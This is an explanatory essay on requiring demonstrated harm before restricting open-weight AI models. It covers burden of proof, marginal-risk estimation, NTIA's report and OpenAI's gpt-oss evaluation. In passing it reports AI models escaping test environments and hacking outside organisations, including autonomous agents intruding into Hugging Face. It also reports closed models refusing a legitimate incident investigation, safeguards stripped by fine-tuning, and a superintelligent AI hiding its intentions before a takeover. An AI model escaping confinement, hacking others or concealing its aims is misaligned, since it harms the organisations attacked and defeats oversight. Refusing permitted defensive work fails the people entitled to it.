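# Requiring demonstrated real-world harm before restricting AI models

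## What it means to require demonstrated harm

The demonstrated-harm standard allows a government to restrict an AI model only once there is evidence that the model causes harm or materially helps someone cause it. Under the opposite rule, the rule-out standard, the developer must show before release that a dangerous capability is absent or contained. The choice between them matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

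In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the training material. On the company's own benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The model still outperformed its predecessor, and no outsider had verified the figures.

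Now suppose an official had the power to allow or forbid publication. The same facts about the model would probably lead to different decisions under the two standards. Under the demonstrated-harm standard, the official has to produce the evidence. Very little exists before publication, when nobody can point to an attack that the released weights helped with, so the official most likely allows the release. Under the rule-out standard, Moonshot has to produce the evidence. A score that fell by 9.5 points suggests that the capability is reduced but still present, so the release probably waits.

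In reality, Moonshot made the choice. It put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as TechNode reported on 5 November in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Developers normally make these decisions themselves. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that developers alone judge whether to release, with no shared standard to guide them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight policy in the EU, the US, China, the UK and international forums, likewise found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

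### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it does with an input. Training sets their values. A developer with a closed model keeps the weights private, runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it, which is how the leading American laboratories have traditionally worked, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. A developer with an open-weight model publishes the file. (Open source is a separate matter of publishing the code, though some models are open in both ways.)

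NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, explains that users can adapt a published model for far less than it costs to train one, and can strip out its safeguards in the process. They can also run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it or cut them off. Running it locally is a real advantage for a hospital that would rather not send patient records to an outside company.

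The developer also cannot take the file back. Hugging Face can delete its copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can pass them on. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. However, NTIA notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be put under legal pressure. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot places in the 3-trillion-parameter class, seems to be such a model.

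### Three strengths of the demand

Requiring demonstrated harm can mean at least three things, and people can easily switch between them mid-argument without noticing.

The most demanding version of the requirement is observed harm, meaning that someone was hurt and the model contributed. To show this, investigators have to discover that the attacker used a model and then work out whether it made any difference. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer has no record of the conversation to give them.

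A less demanding version requires measured uplift, meaning a controlled study that shows the model provides material help. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model and baseline tools than with the baseline tools alone. Researchers usually assign volunteers at random to use either the internet alone, as the baseline, or the internet plus the model, and then compare the two groups' results.

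Marginal risk is the risk a model adds over what would exist without it, so estimates of it depend on the baseline. In a hypothetical trial, 20 of 100 volunteers finish a task with the internet alone and 30 of 100 finish it with the new model added, an uplift of 10 percentage points. If 28 of 100 finish the same task with an older model that anyone can already download, the new model's uplift over the older one is 2 points, and both figures are correct.

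The least demanding version accepts a reasoned threat model, which is an account of who would do what harm, by which steps, and with what help from the AI model. Each step needs some evidence, such as a test result or a documented case, but nobody has to have been hurt or to have run a trial with volunteers.

Much real evidence fits only the last version. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint test of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One part simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3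 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Those numbers describe Kimi K3 working by itself. They are decent evidence that the model can carry an intrusion of this kind about halfway and occasionally to the end, which is one step of a threat model. They don't measure uplift, because the testers did not compare people who had the model with people who lacked it, and they don't show observed harm, because no real company was attacked. The other steps are who would try such an intrusion and whether a real security team would stop them. Both need separate evidence, and the simulation did not test the second because it had no active defenders.

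In September 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the closed model Claude, disclosed five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The company regarded the cases as evidence of capability, but it would not assert that the scientists intended harm and could not show that anyone would ever use that capability to develop a weapon. The cases would not satisfy someone who requires observed harm, but they give someone who accepts a reasoned threat model evidence that real users have taken one of its steps.

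The ranking of evidence from observed harm down to a reasoned threat model mostly reflects how hard the evidence is to get, which doesn't always match how persuasive it should be. An incident in which a model saved an attacker ten minutes is observed harm of a sort, but a regulator might learn much more from a large trial with a clear result.

### Who must show it, and how much

Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof, which determines who must prove a claim, from the standard of proof, which determines how strong the proof must be. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In most civil suits, the claimant must show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

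The demonstrated-harm and rule-out standards are mainly rules about who bears the burden of proof. The demonstrated-harm standard places it on whoever wants the restriction, while the rule-out standard places it on the developer. Neither specifies how much proof is enough. Under the demonstrated-harm standard, the requirement could be observed harm, measured uplift or a reasoned threat model.

Among proposals that require developers to rule out harm, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest attempt to set a threshold. It proposes that regulators name categories of risk and an acceptable level for each, and that developers present evidence that they stay below those levels. Its illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock from automation. The developer carries the burden of proof in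 both categories, but the permitted risk is a hundred times higher for the economic shock. The approach is borrowed from older industries. American nuclear regulators, for instance, expect a reactor design to show less than one instance of core damage in 10,000 years.

A developer would make such a showing in a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (2024) defines as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. It cites a California bill from that year that applied the rule-out standard by calling for a "positive safety determination" excluding hazardous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer could use, including inability (the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm) and control (measures around the system prevent it from doing so). The control argument is much harder to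 make for open-weight models, because users can remove the measures. Moonshot tried for something closer to inability by filtering its training data.

The burden of proof and the standard of proof can also have opposite effects on how strict a rule is. Özcan and colleagues recount that before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a copy to perform malicious tasks. It released the model after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than others already available. OpenAI took on the burden of proof, but it also chose the standard. A regulator that applied the rule-out standard and accepted evidence like OpenAI's could easily let through more models than one that applied the demonstrated-harm standard and treated a reasoned threat model as sufficient.

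The burden of proof matters most when no one has studied a model's risks. The demonstrated-harm standard then allows the model's release, while the rule-out standard prevents it. This happens often enough to matter because most research on model capabilities covers models that are already public. NTIA concluded in 2024 that evidence justifying restrictions on a model's weights might emerge only after the developer had released them.

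Some proposals fall between the two rules. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer recommended if-then commitments. Under these, a developer or a government decides in advance that if a model shows capability X, protections Y must be in place. Much as under the demonstrated-harm standard, no protection is compulsory until there is evidence. But the trigger is a test result instead of an injury, and developers have to keep testing.

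### From disclosure to a ban

A restriction is any legal limit on a model, and these limits vary widely. The mildest are disclosure rules, such as requiring developers to publish their test results. In November 2026, US officials were considering a disclosure rule for users of models, which would require American companies to say on their websites if they use Chinese AI, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

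Compulsory testing before release goes further. The US programme that President Trump's June 2026 order called for is voluntary, so it is not a restriction. According to sources cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, the White House told companies in August that the programme would leave out Chinese open-weight models.

Restrictions other than testing can limit who gets a model and when. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* describes staged release, in which the developer widens access as it learns what happens at each stage. It also describes licences for firms that want the weights, and export controls on the weights. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to confine its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. A government can also limit where people use a model without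 restricting the model itself. In November, two House committee chairmen urged a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

The strictest measure is a general ban on releasing model weights. A government can instead ban only selected models. In July, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred this approach for Chinese open-weight models, as summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

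A person can believe that regulators should have evidence of harm before banning a model's release, but not before requiring its developer to publish test results. Whether evidence of harm should come first therefore depends on the restriction.

### Why the question is live

Open-weight models are improving quickly. The Decoder reports that the UK institute put their lag behind the best closed models at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and has since put it at four to seven months. A regulator can therefore get a rough idea of what open-weight models will be able to do next spring from this autumn's closed models. Developers cannot recall any weights they publish in the meantime. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

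Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that it is still unclear what any legislation would look like. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). More than 70 companies had urged policymakers in a July letter not to prohibit these models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* instead called for a law requiring developers to reduce risks to acceptable levels, whether or not they publish the weights.

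The harms that people fear most have not happened. Transformer observed in 2024 that no AI system had yet helped an amateur design a biological weapon or carried out a catastrophic cyberattack. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations, according to The Straits Times. These incidents were serious but fell far short of mass casualties or comparable economic loss, and they involved the companies' own models under test. In July 2026, a commentator wrote in Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* that Chinese open-weight models did not yet appear capable of much damage, but that future ones could be.

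## The argument for waiting for evidence, and who makes it

People who want governments to wait for evidence rarely set out their whole case in one place. Pieced together from their letters and essays, it has four premises:

1. Restricting a model has real costs, and people start paying them immediately.
2. Only the risk that the model adds to what already exists can justify those costs.
3. The best studies so far find that models add little risk.
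4. If models were dangerous, misuse would appear while governments still had time to act.

Governments should therefore leave models unrestricted until evidence of harm arrives.

Advocates of waiting for evidence spend much of their effort on the downsides of restrictions, because if there were none, a government could impose restrictions on a hunch. But those downsides and a good record so far aren't enough to justify waiting, because the next model might be more dangerous than the ones researchers have studied. Advocates also need some reason to expect that a warning would come before a disaster.

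The case for waiting depends heavily on whether smaller incidents would give warning before a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restriction costs $2 billion a year and good evidence about the danger will take three years to arrive. Waiting would save $6 billion. If the restriction were certain to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, waiting would be cheaper only if the chance of that catastrophe striking without warning in those three years were below 0.6%. Someone who expects smaller incidents to come first can put the chance well below that.

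### What restrictions cost

The most prominent recent list of the drawbacks of restricting AI models is an open letter from technology companies, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just come close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports of the number of signatories differ because more kept joining. NVIDIA posted the letter with 25 signatories on 24 July, Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day.

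The signatories argue first that open weights strengthen competition. A start-up can build on a published model without training its own, and rival hosts can sell access to the same model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that this pushes prices towards the cost of the computing. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the Chinese model GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at roughly a fifth of the cost.

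A law can drive open models off the market without banning them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected in a letter to the bill's author (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She expected developers to stop releasing open models if they became liable for what other people did with them. She also thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. As evidence that companies respond to such rules, she cited Meta's decision to withhold its advanced multimodal models from Europe. This is a real example, but one company's decision isn't much evidence.

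Researchers would lose access too. With the weights, an auditor can look for faults that a developer might miss or conceal, such as a tendency to write backdoors into code, and a specialist can retrain the model for a hospital or a legal office. Developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). These counts don't measure the derivatives' quality, but they show that many people were experimenting.

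The best concrete example comes from cyber defence. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, investigated an intrusion into its systems by autonomous AI agents, which turned out to be OpenAI's. The log of the attack held more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried to analyse the log with closed models through commercial services. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the log were not sent to an outside provider.

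This was a real emergency in which an open-weight model did work that the closed ones refused, so it deserves a fair amount of weight. But it supports a narrower conclusion than "don't restrict open models", because GLM-5.2 was already public and a limit on later, more dangerous models would not have taken it away from Hugging Face. Closed developers could also vet defenders in advance. Anthropic gives selected organisations early use of its cyber models through Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web, although no such programme seems to have helped Hugging Face that week. Hugging Face, which signed the July letter, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

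Advocates also claim, more generally, that broad access to models favours defenders. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, and that cheap local models may be the only economical way to do jobs such as phishing detection at that scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the general claim in his reply to the letter, which Anthropic published. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and he worries most about biology, where a capable model might help an attacker quickly while a defence takes years to build. Both may be right, since Stout's examples all come from cybersecurity.

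Restrictions could also leave everyone dependent on a few firms. The AI Frontiers essayist calls this "digital feudalism", in which businesses automate their work with tools they can only rent. Rented tools can be taken away, as in June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). A government can't withdraw open weights that a company has already downloaded. This is the main objection to releasing them, but also their main attraction for a business that fears losing its supplier.

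Other countries have a stronger version of the same worry. A Hindustan Times editorial, *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, points out that relying on a single supplier lets one government switch off another nation's capability overnight.

Finally, if American models are restricted, people may switch to foreign ones. The Manhattan Institute says Chinese laboratories are already the global default for open weights, with developers increasingly starting from Qwen or DeepSeek. It adds that independent testers find the safeguards on these models much easier to bypass with prompts than those on American models. If that's right, a rule that stops American releases could leave people using less secure models. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, argue that influence is also at stake, because whoever supplies the models that others build on supplies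 the infrastructure for the world's AI systems.

The supply of Chinese models may not last, however. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on some of its most advanced AI technology. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft thresholds include two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. If Beijing adopts the rules and applies them to published weights, American restrictions would push fewer users towards the best Chinese models and would also leave users with fewer alternatives.

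These authors make a good case that restrictions cause losses, but they reason mostly from examples and incentives, and none of them estimates the total loss. Its size must also depend heavily on the restriction. A ban on publishing weights would cause nearly every loss on the list, whereas a duty to publish test results would cause very few.

### Added risk and early warning

Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz states the second premise most directly. In his 2024 essay *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, he argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risk of AI relative to existing computer systems.

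Casado defines marginal risk unusually strictly, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. He gives internet worms as a past example. If a model made ordinary fraud twice as common, it would add a great deal of risk by the usual definition but arguably none by Casado's, because fraud is an old problem with laws already in place.

To support the third premise, that models add little, advocates cite reviews and past false alarms more often than individual trials. Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, and cited NTIA's 2024 advice to monitor open models but not restrict them yet. Casado recalls that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that despite fears about deepfakes, there was no meaningful example of them skewing the 2024 US presidential election. Some biosecurity sceptics point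 to the difficulty of the physical work. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists tacit expertise (practical skill that written instructions don't fully convey), laboratory access, materials and equipment among the hard constraints on making weapons.

It is reasonable to discount an alarm somewhat after a run of false ones, but past false alarms are weak grounds for confidence about 2026, because the models in Casado's examples were far less capable. The AI Frontiers essay also goes too far when it asserts that the best models offer bad actors only negligible advantages. It makes this claim after quoting the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found the real-world effect of AI on bad actors' ability to develop pandemic pathogens "unclear". That finding is also compatible with a large advantage.

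Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) gives the fullest defence of the fourth premise. Its author expects the public to resist preparing for a disaster, then to demand action, perhaps too much, after the first small one. The argument for waiting therefore relies on small disasters coming before large ones. The author reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. An attack by mail that would have killed one person might then kill two, and the government would react long before anyone could wipe out a town. Criminal hacking would give earlier and more frequent warnings.

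The author also raises the strongest objection to this, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The author answers that better tools would probably lead to more attempts as well as deadlier ones, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. The second answer holds only if a government alarmed by hacking would also restrict models because of their biological risks, which seems plausible but is hardly guaranteed.

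The author argues for waiting more reluctantly than the companies do. The author thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long term, and opposes early action largely because it would use up political capital and fail. The author makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, since an intelligent adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready.

### Why advocates distrust speculative harms

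The four premises reflect a worry about what happens if governments don't insist on evidence. People can imagine a general-purpose technology causing any number of harms. Casado complains that AI policy has become a proxy battle in which everybody airs their anxieties. A regulator who acted on every fear would eventually have no freedoms left to restrict, so regulators need some way to choose among them. The AI Frontiers essayist adds that we wouldn't accept limits on speech, groceries, electricity or the web without specific and compelling evidence of harm.

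Some fears also can't be disproved. If testers find that a model gives no help with a weapon, a worried official can reply that the testers missed something, that users will modify the model, or that the next model will be different. If no test result would persuade officials to lift a restriction, they could use the fear to justify almost any level of control.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard took this reasoning furthest in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm, so a government that insists on safe models must stop people from using the models directly and let them use only a narrow service. Enforcing that, he says, would eventually mean monitoring what people do on their personal computers. He would instead regulate risky uses, where the harms are real and somebody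 is clearly responsible.

Howard is right about guarantees, but few proposals for the rule-out standard demand one. Wasil and colleagues, for instance, would ask a developer to show only that a risk stays below a stated level. An open-weight developer might still find that very hard to show, partly for Howard's reasons. Officials can also address the problem of unfalsifiable fears without waiting for victims, by requiring a threat model whose steps can each be tested and dropping the restriction if enough of them fail.

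Advocates also expect established companies to gain from the rules. A developer that keeps its weights private can comply with a licence, an export control or a liability rule more easily than one that has released them. Stout thinks a ban on open models would legally protect a few American firms from competition. Howard expects a licensing board to become a target for capture, because it would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world. If they're right, mistaken restrictions may be hard to remove because the firms that benefit will defend them, which strengthens the case for getting the evidence first.

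### How much evidence each advocate wants

All of these people ask for evidence, but of different kinds. The strictest standard is observed harm, followed by measured uplift and then a reasoned threat model.

Lofgren's letter of 7 August 2024 belongs with the arguments for requiring observed harm. She supported action against "demonstrable" risks, and her examples, such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes, were mostly harms already happening. She contrasted these with "hypothetical" existential risks. She also objected that the science was immature, because nobody yet had standardised tests for the critical harms named in the bill. She might therefore have accepted good test results had they existed. She incorrectly wrote that developers would have to adhere to guidance that did not yet exist; the bill only required them to consider it, as The Nation (2024) pointed out.

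Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. Lofgren praised the decision, but his reasons were quite different from hers. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. An analysis of where capabilities are heading can be done without a victim or a trial with volunteers, so his demand is compatible with a reasoned threat model. It is the mildest demand in the group, and people who cite his veto to support waiting until harm occurs are misreading it.

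Casado wants thorough research on marginal risk, which is closest to measured uplift. The AI Frontiers essay is harder to classify. Its author sometimes writes as if only proven harm could justify a restriction, but actually proposes that the evidence for a restriction should meet a minimum threshold of confidence and that officials should weigh the risk against the benefits. That also seems closest to measured uplift. The author applies the test only to rules that chill or restrict open development. Under the proposal, governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release and have developers share the findings, which the author considers a modest form of transparency.

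The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, names no evidence that would justify restricting open models. Its author considers lost innovation and liberty a greater risk "right now" than any security problem. Since published threat models evidently haven't persuaded the author, the demand must be for measured uplift at least. (The piece also attributes the attack on Hugging Face to Claude, when the agents were OpenAI's.)

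In the July 2026 letter, the signatories favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but they never say that a law must wait for an injury. The phrase appears alongside benchmarking and adversarial testing in a sentence about what openness makes possible. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature" restrictions but don't explain when a restriction stops being premature. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of released weights, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they object to prohibition as the response.

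Amodei also says that evidence should decide the matter. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to find out whether open ones pose more risk. He and the signatories therefore agree more than the public quarrel suggested. They disagree about what should happen before the evidence exists. Amodei would require developers to test a capable model before releasing it, while the signatories would rather early restrictions didn't delay the release.

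### Who gains from each answer

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Forlini, who covered the letter for Fortune, doubted that the companies' stated concern for democracy and American leadership explained their positions. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit builds its service on other companies' models and would welcome lower prices. The Hindustan Times editorial notes that Meta's open Llama models undercut closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies and had lobbied against SB 1047, warning of lost innovation and investment. Critics can easily suspect that such firms call for evidence in order to delay regulation.

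Anthropic has interests on the other side, because free competitors threaten its business. It sells closed models at premium prices, reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The Hindustan Times editorial observes that Amodei's preferred remedies, including chip controls and compulsory testing, favour companies that already own the computing power. Amodei replies that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that this has never been his goal.

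OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain, because both companies sell closed models and the letter defends their free competitors. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which had to work closely with officials before its own June release, may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. If so, its signature was also self-interested, but a leading closed developer saw more to lose from government control than from open rivals. That counts a little against the idea that incumbents always profit from restrictions.

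## Marginal risk: harm compared with what already exists

The second premise in the case for waiting is that only the risk a model adds can justify restricting it. This marginal risk is the difference between two probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model, existing defences}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no model, existing defences})$$

Suppose some kind of attack has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, and publishing a model would raise that to 2.1%. The marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, a 5% increase over the existing risk. For harms that happen every day, such as fraud, analysts can use the expected number of victims instead of a probability.

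Marginal risk is the probability of harm with the model minus the probability without it, because restricting the model can't prevent harm that would have happened anyway. The difference is hard to measure because nobody can observe the world with the model before its release, or the world without it afterwards.

### Six steps, with phishing as the example

The standard method for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors came mostly from universities and non-profits, though a few worked at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. They adapted six steps from threat modelling in computer security. Here are the steps applied to phishing, with invented numbers:

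1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse and who would commit it. In this case a low-skilled scammer plans a campaign of personalised emails and leaves the writing to an open model.
2. Existing risk. Without the model, the scammer sends 10,000 emails a month and gets money out of five people.
3. Existing defences. Filters stop 95% of the emails, so 500 reach an inbox and 1% of those recipients pay.
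4. Evidence of marginal risk. Suppose a study finds that 3% of recipients fall for the model's emails, and that the filters catch them as often as before. The scammer now has 15 victims a month, so the model adds ten.
5. Ease of defending against the new risk. If email providers can improve their filters to stop 98%, only 200 emails arrive and six people pay.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. These figures assume that the scammer sends no more emails than before. If the model makes it easy to send ten times as many, they are far too low.

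In the fifth step, the scammer has six victims with the model and would have only two without it, because the filters have improved, so the model adds four. Comparing the six with the number of victims before the model existed shows an increase of only one, which understates the marginal risk because it ignores the better filters. A model can keep adding harm even as society gets better at defending itself.

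Kapoor and colleagues scored Hazell's 2023 phishing study against the same steps. Hazell identified the threat clearly and gave examples of successful scams, but did not estimate how much damage phishing does overall. The study discussed some defences with little analysis of how well they work, and gave no evidence that open models help anyone get past the filters in email services and operating systems. It also left its main assumptions unexamined, including the assumption that writing the emails is a real obstacle for scammers. Such content may already be cheap to produce without AI.

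### What the other studies left out

The phishing study was one of seven they scored, each on a different misuse, and six were incomplete. A study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably larger. A cybersecurity analysis did not clearly identify the attackers. A biosecurity study described its threat well but did not cover how someone might attempt bioterrorism without a model. The one complete analysis was of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a harm that was already happening and could be studied directly.

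Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the existing research could not establish how much risk open models add. People sometimes cite this result as if it showed that open models add little risk, but a study that never measured the baseline can't show whether the marginal risk is large or small. Kapoor and colleagues also said that such incomplete studies are not necessarily flawed.

They also applied the framework to two misuses and reached opposite conclusions. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no successful malicious use of open models for this purpose and partly because attackers already had good tools. One of their stated assumptions was that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Even if that assumption still holds, their estimate is out of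 date, because an open model like Kimi K3 can now sometimes complete a simulated corporate intrusion.

They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but an open model adapted to a particular person lets someone with no skill produce them, and there had already been real victims. Even so, they did not recommend restricting the underlying models, many of which run on a phone or laptop. They thought it more feasible to act against the specially adapted versions and the distribution of the images. Restricting the model may therefore not be the best response even when the marginal risk is clearly positive.

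### How the baseline changes the answer

The "no model" world still contains search engines, older open models and closed models, and an analyst has to decide which of them to include in the baseline. Studies that compare a model with the internet alone measure everything that AI models have added since search engines, which is useful for judging AI as a whole but of little use for judging the latest release. Comparing the model with earlier open models isolates what the latest release adds.

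A comparison with closed models depends on how well their safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users can sometimes get around the safeguards. An open model adds almost no risk if attackers can already get everything they want from a closed model of equal ability, but it could add a lot if the closed model's safeguards mostly hold.

An analyst who uses closed models as the baseline and treats their safeguards as useless can justify almost any open release. An open model that stays a few months behind the closed ones would never count as adding risk, however dangerous both become.

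Closed models can also disappear from the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that providers can withdraw them quickly. If someone had published an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 the day before the Trump administration forced Mythos 5 off the market, the open model's marginal risk over closed models would have risen sharply the next day, even though the model itself had not changed.

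For a decision about a single release, the sensible baseline is what a realistic attacker could use at the time, including closed models to the extent that their safeguards fail. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. It also cautions that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm will follow, because users keep modifying the model.

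### How NTIA used the idea

The US government based its main study of open weights on marginal risk. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to report on models whose weights are widely available. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments before publishing *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

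NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater for open models than for closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines. And it had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from open models already available. In effect, NTIA compared each new open model with the most dangerous of these alternatives.

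This test is demanding, and a danger that open and closed models share equally does not meet it. NTIA recognized this problem and added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model. It wanted the government to manage the risks of both kinds of model. The comparison was meant only to avoid treating open models more harshly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

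In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting model weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. Advocates of waiting usually quote only the first finding. NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed that the government choose specific risks, attach measurable indicators to each, and set thresholds at which it would consider acting. NTIA said that restrictions on access to models should require "significant evidence of risk", but that the government could compel audits earlier where it had the authority.

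One of the indicators was the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open one. Officials can use that time to test the closed model and decide what to do. The current lag of four to seven months is long enough to test a model, but probably not to pass a law, so the thresholds and the legal powers would have to exist beforehand. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

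NTIA also argued that a ban would prevent the research needed to learn whether a ban was justified. This argument is fair for harms that depend on how people use open models, but weaker for dangerous capabilities, which testers can often measure in closed models first, as NTIA recommended.

### How OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss

The most detailed use of marginal risk by a developer came with gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what an attacker could do by modifying the weights, which tests of the model as released would miss. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained versions of gpt-oss to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

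OpenAI then compared these modified versions of gpt-oss with existing models, using o3 as the closed baseline. In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two performed about equally. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored below o3 throughout, and without hints, no model made any progress in the simulated networks.

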